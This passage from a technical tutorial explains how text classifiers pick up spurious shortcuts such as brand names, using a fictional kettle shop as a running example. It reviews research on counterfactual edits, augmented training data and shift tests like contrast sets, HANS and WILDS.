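- The weights must not usually put more than 80% on the same version.
- The weights must vary with the content as the classifier's predictions imply. For example, more positive wording should increase the weight on the Orvella version.

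The checks don't require labels, but they can reject good weights. In the Orvella data, 80% of the reviews mention the rival, so the optimal weight on the rival's version exceeds 80% for every review that leans negative. If most incoming reviews lean negative, the second check will fail even though the weights are right.

### How well the averaging works

Matton and colleagues tested the method on six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and the spurious attribute was an added sentence in which the user said the solution was correct, said it was incorrect, or expressed uncertainty. In the other task, the models used biographies to distinguish attorneys from paralegals, and the spurious attribute was gender. The attribute was strongly correlated with the label in the training data (for instance,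 95% of the attorneys were men), and the test data reversed this correlation.

The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing scores 0.5, and a score near zero means the ranking is almost completely backwards. Models fine-tuned on all tokens learned to predict both the whole text and the label.

| Model | Task | Single prediction | Averaged over edits | Trained on balanced data |
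|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all tokens | Mathematics | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Fine-tuned on all tokens | Occupation | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Fine-tuned on labels only | Mathematics | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Fine-tuned on labels only | Occupation | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Not fine-tuned | Mathematics | 0.113 | 0.609 | not applicable |
| Not fine-tuned | Occupation | 0.762 | 0.792 | not applicable |

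The gains are large wherever the models had relied heavily on the attribute. The mathematics result for models without fine-tuning is especially informative because these models already tended to agree with the user, though nobody had trained that shortcut into them for the experiment. On occupations, they relied much less on gender, so there was little for the averaging to correct.

Averaging did better than balanced training in the first row, but the balanced models there were weak. When balanced training covered only the labels, it reached 0.791 in mathematics, well above any of the averaged results. Good rankings also didn't guarantee good decisions, since the averaged mathematics predictions of the models fine-tuned on labels only had an AUROC of 0.676, but just 52.1% of their decisions were correct at the usual threshold of 0.5. All of these models used the plain average.

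Ignoring the attribute lowers performance if the correlation holds. On test data with the same correlation as the training data, the models fine-tuned on all tokens scored 0.961 in mathematics and 0.988 on occupations with single predictions, compared with 0.725 and 0.921 with averaged predictions.

The edits were also easier than many real ones. In mathematics, a program only had to swap one sentence. For the biographies, a language model edited the pronouns, names and titles, a second model judged the results, and automatic checks looked for leftover gender markers and large changes in length. The test set included only paralegal biographies that the editor could successfully rewrite in male, female and neutral versions. Reversing the link required edits to at least 456 of the 582 test biographies, so the test favours methods that can handle this editor's writing.

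Deleting the attribute requires only one prediction, instead of one for each value, so a shop with fifty brands would make 49 fewer predictions per review. For the models fine-tuned on all tokens, removing the opinion gave an AUROC of 0.659, close to the plain average's 0.700, and removing the signs of gender gave 0.919, close to the plain average's 0.913.

### Where targeted edits fail

All of these methods require the builder to name the attribute in advance. Searches such as UNMASK can suggest candidates, but only of the kinds they can represent. Toxicity classifiers have also flagged inoffensive greetings in African American English, and a list of identity terms would not cover that dialect.

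An edit that targets the right attribute may still miss some of the text that reveals it. The editor for the biographies had to change names inside email addresses, and the earlier swap of brand names left "Vellatherm" behind. At prediction time, a leftover clue keeps the weight the classifier has already given it. If training split the 2.20 equally between "Orvella" and "Vellatherm", swapping only the brand name leaves 1.10 in both versions. Even completely removing the brand name's influence would then give the mildly negative review a 52% chance of being positive instead of 27%.

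A more thorough editor has more chances to invent things. To make a terse restaurant review mention the food, it has to make up an opinion about the food, which is why Feder and colleagues matched reviews by their food ratings. The shop has the same problem with "the Vellatherm base cracked", since the rival sells no such part. The editor can leave the trade name in place, invent a similar fault, or decline to edit the review. Declining avoids false copies, but it leaves out the reviews with the most brand-specific detail, where the shortcut may be strongest.

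Finally, some names are causal. Suppose the shop applied the two-way swap to the training data of the complaint-routing classifier and kept the original labels. With 200 complaints about Orvella and 800 about the rival, the name "Orvella" would appear in 200 texts labelled for Orvella and 800 labelled for the rival. It would therefore be in half of the texts with each label, and its token weight would be zero, even though the name is often the only evidence of where a complaint should go. To keep the data correct, the shop would have to change the label of each swapped text to match the new name.

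## Changing the label with the smallest possible edit

A *label-changing edit* is a minimal change to a text that makes a different label correct. Swapping the brand name in a complaint and updating its destination to match is one example. In the rating task, the editor has to change the opinion instead, so "My Orvella kettle is useless" becomes "My Orvella kettle is superb", and its label becomes "positive". Researchers call a training set that includes such edited copies *counterfactually augmented data*.

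The two reviews differ in one word, so nothing else in them can explain why their labels differ. Suppose editors write a twin for each of the shop's 1,000 reviews. The 180 positive Orvella reviews get negative twins, and the 20 negative ones get positive twins, so "Orvella" occurs in 200 of the 1,000 positive texts and 200 of the 1,000 negative ones, and its token weight is 0. "Vellatherm", the trade name that kept a weight of 2.20 after the two-way brand swap, goes from 90 positive and 10 negative reviews to 100 of each. Its weight is also 0, and the editors didn't have to know that either name was a problem.

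The originals have to stay in the training set. "Orvella" occurs in 20 positive and 180 negative twins, the same counts as after the recall, so a classifier trained only on the twins would learn the opposite shortcut. Adding twins for only some of the reviews weakens the original shortcut but doesn't remove it. With twins for a random tenth of the reviews, the counts are 182 positive and 38 negative, and the word's weight falls from 2.20 to 1.57.

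### Film reviews with the opinion reversed

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit IMDB film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives or ratings, such as changing 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Others added quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, or changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

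The final dataset had 2,440 reviews, each paired with one revised version, with 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing. Each revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65. The researchers read every revised review and rejected roughly 2% because they were spam or the sentiment had not changed.

The table gives accuracy on the original and revised test reviews. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that works from word counts.

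| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both sets together | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

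The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones, and training it on eleven times as many original reviews raised its score by only ten points. Adding 1,707 revised reviews to the 19,000 originals raised it by another fifteen, without lowering its score on original reviews. Linear models trained on only the original or only the revised reviews gave large weights to words such as "horror" and "romantic", which describe a film's genre. Editors had no reason to change those words, so the words no longer predicted the label in the combined data.

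Shortcuts don't explain all of the SVM's drop, because a classifier that counts words may also miss subtle sarcasm. Classifiers trained on revisions by the same group of workers also have an advantage on the revised test reviews. BERT could tell revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, so the edits left traces that a classifier might use.

Texts from other sources are a better test. BERT trained on the combined set scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on tweets and 89.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3% after training on the same number of original reviews. Across five models and three sources, training on the combined set led to higher scores in 14 of 15 comparisons. These test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts. In a later test of four models with equal numbers, training on the combined set led to higher scores in all 12 comparisons,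 but BERT's gain on Amazon fell from 5.1 points to 3.3.

### A linear model of the benefit

That later test comes from *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2021), which also examines why a classifier would use a spurious feature when a causal one is available. In the paper's model, a hidden common cause *z* influences a causal feature *x*₁ and a spurious feature *x*₂, but only *x*₁ determines the label *y*. A linear regression that observes both features exactly gives *x*₂ a coefficient of zero.

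The result changes if *x*₁ is measured with random error. In the simplest case, where *z* adds equally to both features, *y* equals *x*₁ plus noise, and each source of variation has variance 1, the coefficients are 3/(3 + 2*s*) for *x*₁ and *s*/(3 + 2*s*) for *x*₂, where *s* is the variance of the error. They are 1 and 0 without error, but 0.6 and 0.2 when *s* = 1, because *x*₂ then helps predict the true value of *x*₁. In the Orvella case, *x*₁ is the opinion a review expresses and *x*₂ is the brand. The words of a review are recorded without random error, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of meaning, learned from limited data, has a similar effect.

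Editing corresponds to setting *x*₁ without regard to *z*. The spurious feature *x*₂ is then unrelated to the label, so its coefficient is zero however large the observation error is. If the label comes before the text, as it may in reviews, the regression gives *x*₂ some weight even without observation error, and editing removes that weight too.

The model predicts that corrupting causal words in the training data will make a classifier rely more on spurious ones and will reduce accuracy most on text from new sources. Corrupting the other words should improve accuracy there, or at least reduce it less. Kaushik and colleagues tested this on the film reviews by substituting random words for either the words that editors had changed or the words they had left alone. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when all the words in each group were replaced.

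| Model | Words replaced | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Edited | -11 | -28.7 |
| SVM | Unedited | -10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Edited | -18.4 | -31.4 |
| BERT | Unedited | -16.1 | -13.6 |

The SVM results matched the prediction. BERT also lost accuracy on Yelp when the unedited words were corrupted, so its results support only the weaker claim that the edited words carry more of the signal that transfers to other datasets. The pattern did not appear when the words to corrupt were chosen automatically, using attention or gradients.

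### Inference data and the case against editing

The same method has worked less well on natural language inference. In their first study, Kaushik and colleagues had workers revise 2,500 premise–hypothesis pairs from SNLI, changing either sentence so that each of the other two labels became correct. They discarded about 9% of the data after other workers checked the revisions. The training set had 8,300 pairs, a fifth of them originals. BERT trained on this set scored 64.6% on pairs with revised premises, compared with 44.6% when trained on 8,300 original pairs. But on ordinary SNLI pairs, it scored 73.5% with the revised training set and 77.8% with the original pairs. Kaushik and colleagues did not test these models on inference data from another source.

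In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the augmented set, on five random samples of 8,300 SNLI pairs each, and on the 1,700 unedited originals. They then tested each model on MultiNLI, which covers many more kinds of writing. The augmented set did better than the 1,700 originals but no better than the random samples. Since writing a new example takes about as long as editing an old one, they saw no obvious value in paying for edits to use as training data.

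One likely reason is that each edited example shares most of its words with the original. The augmented set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in a random sample of the same size.

The choice of test also matters, because MultiNLI shares many of SNLI's writing habits, including negation in contradictions. A classifier that stopped relying on these habits would gain accuracy on some MultiNLI examples but lose it on others. More SNLI pairs are therefore a stronger alternative on MultiNLI than more reviews from the same shop would be after the Orvella recall. But this can't fully explain the result, because the same thing happened on a test designed to expose the negation shortcut, which ends every hypothesis with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true". RoBERTa did worse on that test after training on the augmented set than after training on the 1,700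 unedited originals alone.

### Causal words that nobody edits

Joshi and He (2021) attribute these failures to causal words that editors leave unchanged, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose "quiet" occurs in 90 positive and 10 negative kettle reviews. It is a causal token, because changing it to "noisy" can turn mild praise into a complaint. But an editor can also reverse a review's verdict while keeping "quiet", by changing "quiet and superb" to "quiet but useless". If all the editors work this way, "quiet" ends up in 100 positive and 100 negative texts, and its weight falls from 2.20 to 0, as the weight of "Vellatherm" did. The counts are the same for both words, so the classifier can't use them to learn that only "quiet" expresses an opinion. It gives a review whose only praise is "it's quiet" a 50% chance of being positive.

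Editors can change a text's label in many ways. When two workers revised the same film review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews.

Joshi and He use a linear model to show that editing too few of the causal features can produce a worse classifier than editing none. They then sort the edits to natural language inference examples by type and train RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edited counterparts, all made with the same type of edit. The table gives accuracy on test examples made with that type of edit and with other types.

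| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Quantifier changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4.4 points but lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest type of edit, reduced accuracy on other types the least. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the training set covered more types of edit, with the total held at 1,400 examples. The effect was less consistent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Training on word replacements in BoolQ improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested, including negation.

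Edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. Joshi and He found that hypotheses with a negation word were even more likely to be contradictions in the augmented data than in the original data, because workers can create a contradiction by inserting "not". Training on augmented rather than unedited data lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7% on MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions. The augmented data also had a stronger link between entailment and words shared by the premise and hypothesis.

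The shop's edits could also create this problem where none existed. Suppose "not" occurs in 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, so its weight is 0. If the editors keep the word when they reverse those reviews, and insert it into 250 other positive reviews to make them negative, it will occur in 100 positive and 350 negative texts, counting both originals and edits. Its weight will then be -1.25, which makes the classifier more likely to label "I was not disappointed" as negative.

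### The myopia problem and a proposed remedy

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the neglect of unedited causal features *myopia*, and work out when it costs more than the shortcut it removes. They divide the weights of a linear classifier into those on edited causal features (with total length *e*), unedited causal features (*u*) and spurious features (*r*). The ideal classifier keeps *e* and *u* and drops *r*. Ordinary training keeps all three, and augmented training keeps only *e*. The cosine of the angle between each classifier and the ideal, which is 1 for a perfect match, is

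- 1/√(1 + *r*²/(*e*² + *u*²)) for ordinary training,
- 1/√(1 + *u*²/*e*²) for augmented training.

When *r* = 2, augmented training scores 0.89 if the edits cover most of the causal signal (*e* = 2, *u* = 1), but only 0.45 if they cover less of it (*e* = 1, *u* = 2). Ordinary training scores 0.75 in both cases. Fan and colleagues suggest that sentiment resembles the first case, since a few opinion words carry most of the signal, while the label of an inference pair can depend on nearly any word.

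In this model, unedited features lose all their weight. Real networks are less extreme, but their errors look similar. One review calls a film predictable, then praises its style and depth. A classifier trained on original reviews gave it a 99% probability of being positive. After training on augmented data, the classifier rated it slightly more likely to be negative. Editors had mostly changed individual words and left the sentence structure alone, and the augmented classifier often made errors where the meaning depended on a "but" or an "if".

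The proposed remedy adds two penalties to the training loss. The first is the invariant risk minimization penalty, with the originals as one environment and the twins as the other. Both "quiet" and "Orvella" predict praise among the originals and complaints among the twins, so this penalty alone has no obvious way to keep one and drop the other. But Fan and colleagues argue that the original data still contain information about unedited causal features that is obscured when the two sets are combined. The second penalty applies to the part of each text's internal representation that has no effect on the prediction, and pushes it to be the same in an original and its twin.

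The table gives average accuracy on data from other sources: three sets of reviews for sentiment, and the two halves of MultiNLI for inference.

| Model and task | Originals only | With human-edited twins | With twins and both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 85.4% | 88.4% | 90.1% |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 90.3% | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| BERT, inference | 54.3% | 63.5% | 64.7% |
| RoBERTa, inference | 67.9% | 71.0% | 72.7% |

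The penalties helped in every setting, though by less than two points in these four. Twins generated by word-substitution programs were much less useful. With two such sets, RoBERTa's sentiment accuracy was 81.6% and 83.8%. The penalties raised these scores to 87.5% and 88.8%, still below the 90.3% RoBERTa reached with the originals alone.

### Which of these results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different tasks and baselines. Edits may help on sentiment but not on inference because they cover more of the causal words in sentiment. Adding edited copies to a fixed set of originals usually helps, but the copies may not help more than new examples bought with the same money.

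Dataset size explains another part. Joshi and He found that augmented inference data beat the same number of unedited pairs on MultiNLI only below about 2,000 examples. Above that size, more unedited pairs kept adding new causal words, while more edits mostly repeated old patterns. This fits Huang and colleagues' result with 8,300 examples. The effect also depends on the model, since augmentation changed BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, within the variation between runs, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

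The remaining conflict is with Fan and colleagues, who report that augmented inference data generally beat the same amount of original data, even with RoBERTa, the same twins and the same MultiNLI test. Their RoBERTa model trained on augmented data scored 71.0%, close to the 70.0% that Joshi and He measured, so the disagreement seems to be mainly about how well the model does when trained on unedited data. For RoBERTa, the finding of no advantage is safer, because two separate groups reached it at this size and Huang and colleagues trained twenty versions per dataset with different settings.

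### Language models as editors

Editing every text by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In 2021, Kaushik and colleagues tested four programs designed to reverse the sentiment of a text. BERT scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews when trained on the original reviews plus a program's output, compared with 80.0% when trained on the originals alone and 83.3% with human edits.

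Polyjuice, which Tongshuang Wu and colleagues released the same year, used a version of GPT-2 trained to produce particular kinds of change, such as negation. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) credits it with improving robustness on several tasks. DISCO (2023) used a large language model guided by a few examples. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues questioned the rule that edits should be minimal. Their system made larger, more varied changes while keeping the text similar to the original, and in some sentiment tests its output was better training data than human edits. That agrees with the finding that variety matters, but a looser edit is also more likely to change the brand along with the opinion.

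Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used newer models on SNLI. The method works as follows:

1. It scores each two-word phrase in the hypotheses by how strongly the phrase predicts a label, multiplied by the logarithm of how often the two occur together. "Nobody is" came first for contradiction. It occurred 1,784 times with that label and never with another.
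2. For examples with high-scoring phrases, GPT-5-mini edits the premise to make another label correct and leaves the hypothesis alone. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it moved two boys on a trampoline "inside".
3. Two language models check each edit, and the method discards it unless both approve.
4. A small classifier called ELECTRA, already trained on SNLI, trains further on 14,631 originals, their twins, and 29,262 other SNLI pairs drawn afresh in each pass.

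The main measure was *consistency*, the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both the original and its twin correctly.

| Training | Accuracy on SNLI | Accuracy on originals and twins | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Further training on originals and twins | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| The same, mixed with other SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

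Before the further training, the classifier got exactly one of the two right in about 36% of the pairs. Mixing ordinary SNLI examples into that training preserved most of its original accuracy without reducing the gain in consistency.

It is unknown how far this carries over to other data, because the same pipeline made both the training twins and the 468 test twins, and the only other test was on SNLI. Román Jaimes checked the test set by hand but gives no label error rate. One of the two judges was GPT-5-mini, which also wrote the edits, so the judges may share its mistakes. The judges also had to treat anything the premise doesn't mention as absent from the scene. That rule suits photo captions, but in other kinds of text it would turn many neutral pairs into contradictions.

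The edits also leave part of the shortcut in place. No twin has the label "neutral", so only a sixth of the combined data, originals and twins together, is neutral. The phrase "tall human" occurred only in neutral originals, and half of the pairs that contain it in the combined data are neutral. A pair with the phrase is therefore three times as likely to be neutral as the average pair, the same ratio as in SNLI.

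Work from 2026 suggests generating good edits is still difficult, particularly for inference. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters edit texts to change a classifier's answer. In English this worked for 87% to 92% of topic examples but only 43% to 51% of inference examples, and the most prominent error was copying the original text. *iFlip* (2026) nearly doubles such success rates, on average, by giving the editor repeated feedback, but this takes much longer.

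A changed prediction doesn't prove that the correct label has changed. Suppose the shop accepts an edit whenever its existing classifier predicts the intended label. In a mildly positive Orvella review, where the other words give log-odds of 0.2, replacing "Orvella" with the rival's name lowers the predicted chance of "positive" from 92% to 45%. The shop would then store a mildly positive review of the rival as negative, which strengthens the shortcut.

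*Macro* (2026) used a filter of this kind when adding generated texts to two topic datasets. Edits from simple prompting lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%, even after filtering, while edits from a model trained for the task raised it on both datasets. These tests used data from the original sources, so they don't show whether good edits help when the data distribution shifts.

### When the spurious attribute is unknown

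The main advantage of label-changing edits is that an editor needs to understand the task but not the distribution shift. Linear classifiers trained on the unedited film reviews gave large weights to "will", "my" and "has" as well as to "horror". Few people would have listed the first three as possibly spurious, and word swaps require such a list. The edits still neutralized them, because an editor can reverse a review's opinion without changing words like "has".

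The same instruction also works for tasks where the name should affect the label. If an editor had to change "My Orvella kettle leaks" so that it should be routed to a different manufacturer, they would replace "Orvella" and keep "leaks". The name would still influence routing, and the fault would lose any accidental link to one company.

The edits discourage the classifier from relying only on words that editors leave unchanged, whether those words are spurious or causal. Asking editors for several twins of the same review, each changing a different part of the opinion, would reduce the damage to words such as "quiet". Comparing token weights before and after editing would show which words had gained or lost influence, though someone who knows the task would still have to judge whether "quiet" should have lost weight. One twin for each of the shop's 1,000 reviews would cost $650 and take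 about 83 hours at the rates paid for the film reviews. If the shop knows that the brand name is the only problem, a program can swap it in seconds.

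## Testing the model under shift and reading the result

A builder who has trained a classifier on edited reviews needs to know whether it still relies on the brand name and whether it still classifies accurately. No single test covers both, so it makes sense to run five, in increasing order of effort: accuracy by label and brand, a test set with the correlation reversed, pairs of texts where the prediction should stay the same, pairs where it should change, and texts from a real new source.

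### Accuracy by label and brand

The first test splits the existing test reviews into four groups, one for each combination of label and brand, and measures accuracy in each. The lowest of the four accuracies is the worst-group accuracy. This takes almost no extra work, but the group most likely to expose the shortcut is also the smallest.

The shop has only 20 negative Orvella reviews. If the classifier gets 14 of them right, its measured accuracy is 70%, and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/20) = 0.20, or 20 points either way. With 400 such reviews, the margin would be 4.5 points. An augmentation that raised measured accuracy from 70% to 80% on the 20 reviews would have corrected just two of them. If the shop keeps only a fifth of its data for testing, the test set will have about four negative Orvella reviews.

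Picking the lowest of several noisy accuracies also makes a classifier look worse than it is. If each of the four groups had 20 reviews and a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 59%.

A low score on one group doesn't always indicate a shortcut. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, report a worst-group accuracy of 0% for two small models on CivilComments, the collection of toxic and harmless comments. Both models had an average accuracy of 88.6% and the same F1 score. A classifier that called every comment harmless would get exactly these scores if 88.6% of the comments were harmless. It would get every toxic comment wrong, whichever identity the comment mentioned. Comparing groups with the same label, such as negative reviews of Orvella and of the rival, is therefore more informative.

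Even a gap between those two groups might only mean that Orvella's unhappy customers complain more mildly. The test also can't detect a shortcut that the builder didn't use to form the groups, such as the trade name "Vellatherm".

### A test set with the correlation reversed

The second test uses the reversed mix of reviews seen after the recall. It is more useful with new reviews, because the shop learns nothing new by resampling existing ones. It can already calculate that result from the group accuracies. Suppose accuracy is 95% on positive Orvella reviews and 70% on negative ones, and 85% and 90% on the rival's. Overall accuracy is then 88.9% with the original mix and 84.1% with the reversed one. The 20-point margin of error on negative Orvella reviews alone makes the second figure uncertain by 3.6 points.

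It can also favor the wrong classifier. The opposite of the brand-only rule scores 66% on the reversed set but only 34% on the original one, so the builder should report both scores. A classifier that ignores the brand should do about equally well on the two sets if the two brands' customers write similarly.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, used reversed test sets to compare seven types of shortcut, grouped into occurrence (certain words appear), style (how the text is written) and concept (what the text discusses). For the simplest type, they added "honestly" to 0% of one-star Yelp reviews, 25% of two-star reviews, and so on up to 100% of five-star reviews. In the reversed test set, the word appeared in all of the one-star reviews and none of the five-star ones.

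The table gives macro F1 scores for BERT and for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The first five rows are for Yelp reviews and the last two are for beer reviews, where the models predicted the rating for how the beer feels in the mouth.

| Shortcut linked to the rating | BERT, same link | BERT, reversed | Llama 3, same link | Llama 3, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 0.625 | 0.314 | 0.555 | 0.456 |
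| Any of 15 phrases like "honestly" | 0.634 | 0.431 | 0.701 | 0.691 |
| A country rather than a city | 0.652 | 0.318 | 0.689 | 0.671 |
| Formal rather than casual style | 0.612 | 0.397 | 0.646 | 0.395 |
| Shakespeare's style rather than Hemingway's | 0.605 | 0.271 | 0.515 | 0.432 |
| A passage on aroma rather than appearance | 0.786 | 0.658 | 0.721 | 0.702 |
| Praise or criticism of the aroma | 0.905 | 0.694 | 0.667 | 0.441 |

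In the third row, the countries and cities in the test reviews did not occur in the training reviews, so BERT must have learned to distinguish countries from cities rather than memorized the names. Masking a list of names may therefore not fix a shortcut like this.

Llama 3 was far less affected than BERT by most of the inserted words, but more affected by formal style. Larger models were not always more robust. With "honestly", the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 0.514 to 0.472, while that of the 13-billion-parameter version fell from 0.723 to 0.161. This comparison calls for caution because the smaller model started with a low score, and a model that has learned little from its training data may also have learned little about the shortcut.

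Zhou and colleagues also tested three training methods designed to resist shortcuts, and none resisted all seven types. One method, A2R, selects which sentences to base its prediction on. Its score barely changed when the link with the country or city was reversed (0.505 to 0.501); the country or city always appeared in a sentence of its own. But its score fell from 0.511 to 0.191 when the link with formal style was reversed, because style affects every sentence. A fix that works for a brand name may therefore fail for the way a brand's customers write.

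### Pairs where the prediction should stay the same

The third test is to apply the brand swap described earlier to every test review and count how often the predicted label changes. Unlike the first two tests, it doesn't require labeled reviews.

The sample size still matters. If no prediction changes in 50 pairs, the true rate of change could be as high as 6%. With 300 pairs, the upper limit is about 1%. The direction of the changes also matters. If 12 predictions change and all 12 become more favourable when the review names Orvella, the classifier is using the name as evidence of praise. If six become more favourable and six become less favourable, the classifier may just be unstable.

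The builder should also record how far the probabilities move, since a swap rarely reverses the decision on an emphatic review.

A builder who doesn't know which words to edit can use the model to find them. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, automated this for models with at most half a billion parameters, trained for a single task. *Metamorphic testing* is a software-testing method that checks how a program's outputs for related inputs compare, which is useful when nobody has worked out the correct output for each one. The most successful version of their procedure worked as follows:

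1. It hid each word in turn and found the one whose absence lowered the model's confidence in its answer most.
2. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, rewrote the text with that word removed or weakened.
3. A second model checked that the original and the edited text each entailed the other, and GPT-2 checked that the edit hadn't made the text much less natural.
4. The procedure counted the edits that passed both checks and changed the prediction.

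Deleting the most influential word changed the prediction of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 17.6% of SST-2 sentences. The change also passed the checks on only 1.7% of sentences, so skipping the checks would have made the model look about ten times as fragile.

The full procedure produced verified changes for 4.6% of the edits, averaged over three datasets and four models. The rate was 3.9% when the procedure chose the word at random and about 1.5% for plain deletion. Most of the improvement over deletion therefore came from having a language model write the edits rather than from finding the influential word.

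Some of the changes point to clear shortcuts. Removing the news agency name "(AFP)" from a headline about European shares changed the headline's predicted category. Removing "bug" from a software report had the same effect, even when the report still described an error.

Other changes are harder to interpret because the most influential word is often a causal one. If an edit weakens "superb" to "good" in a mixed review, even a reliable classifier might change its prediction. The checks were also lenient enough to pass an edit that turned "a fresh perspective" into "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". People judged that 94.7% of the edits that passed the entailment check kept the correct label, but verified changes are so rare that even a few bad edits could account for a sizeable share of them.

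### Pairs where the prediction should change

A classifier that gives every review the same answer passes the previous test perfectly. The fourth test is a *contrast set*, which Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020. It consists of test examples and slightly edited versions of them, most with a different correct label. The label-changing edits are like those described earlier, but here they are used as test data.

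The table shows how three extreme classifiers would score on both kinds of pair. In the last two columns, a pair counts as correct only if the classifier gets both versions right. The routing column assumes simple complaints that name one maker.

| What the classifier uses | Ratings: predictions changed by swapping the brand | Ratings: both right after the opinion is reversed | Routing: both right after the maker is changed |
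|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always the same answer) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the brand name | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Everything except the brand name | 0% | up to 100% | 0% |

The third classifier is what the shop wants for ratings, but it is useless for sending complaints to the right manufacturer. The swap test doesn't distinguish between these uses because it is based on the assumption that the name shouldn't count. Scoring the pairs jointly also matters, because the first two classifiers get exactly one review right in every pair with a reversed opinion and would have 50% accuracy on those pairs if each review were scored separately.

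A contrast set covers only the kinds of change its editors think of. If they reverse every opinion by replacing an adjective, the set won't show whether the model classifies "I wanted to love it" correctly. The film-review editors needed five minutes per review, and at that rate 400 pairs would take about 33 hours.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, an inference test with misleading word overlap, built from 30 templates with 1,000 examples generated from each. Predicting entailment from shared words gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong answer in the other half. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found 2,158 MultiNLI training examples where this shortcut works and only 261 where it fails, so an ordinary test on MultiNLI could hardly expose it.

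They also checked that the task was fair. Crowd workers scored 76% and linguists 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the shortcut worked or not, so the shortcut probably didn't cause their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples from the same templates to the training data, and most of the models did very well on HANS. But when they withheld some templates from training, the results were mixed. BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the added data, in which no passive sentence entailed the hypothesis. Anyone who trains a model on edited reviews should likewise test it on a kind of edit missing from the training data, preferably made by a different editor.

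### Texts from a new source

Texts from another shop, year or group of customers also contain changes that nobody thought to include in an edited test. The table lists benchmarks that researchers use to test models on such texts, along with HANS, which is constructed rather than natural. All scores are for models trained in the ordinary way.

| Benchmark | What changes | Usual score | Score under the shift | Model |
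|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews in WILDS | The reviewers are new | 71.9% on average | 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | DistilBERT |
| CivilComments in WILDS | The mix of identities and toxicity | 92.2% on average | 56.0% on the worst group | DistilBERT |
| HANS | Shared words no longer imply entailment | 84.1% on MultiNLI | Mostly below 10% where the shortcut fails | BERT |
| BOSS, sentiment | The type of text | 90.9% on Amazon reviews | 75.2% on film reviews, 49.9% on tweets, 47.4% on deliberately difficult sentences | T5-large |

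The original paper, *WILDS* (2020), warns against treating the whole difference between two such scores as the effect of the shift. Suppose the shop's classifier scores 88% on its own reviews and 80% on another shop's. The second shop's reviews may be harder to classify. To find out, the builder can train another classifier on a mixture that includes some of the second shop's labelled reviews and test it on the rest. If it scores 82%, the shift accounts for only about two of the eight points.

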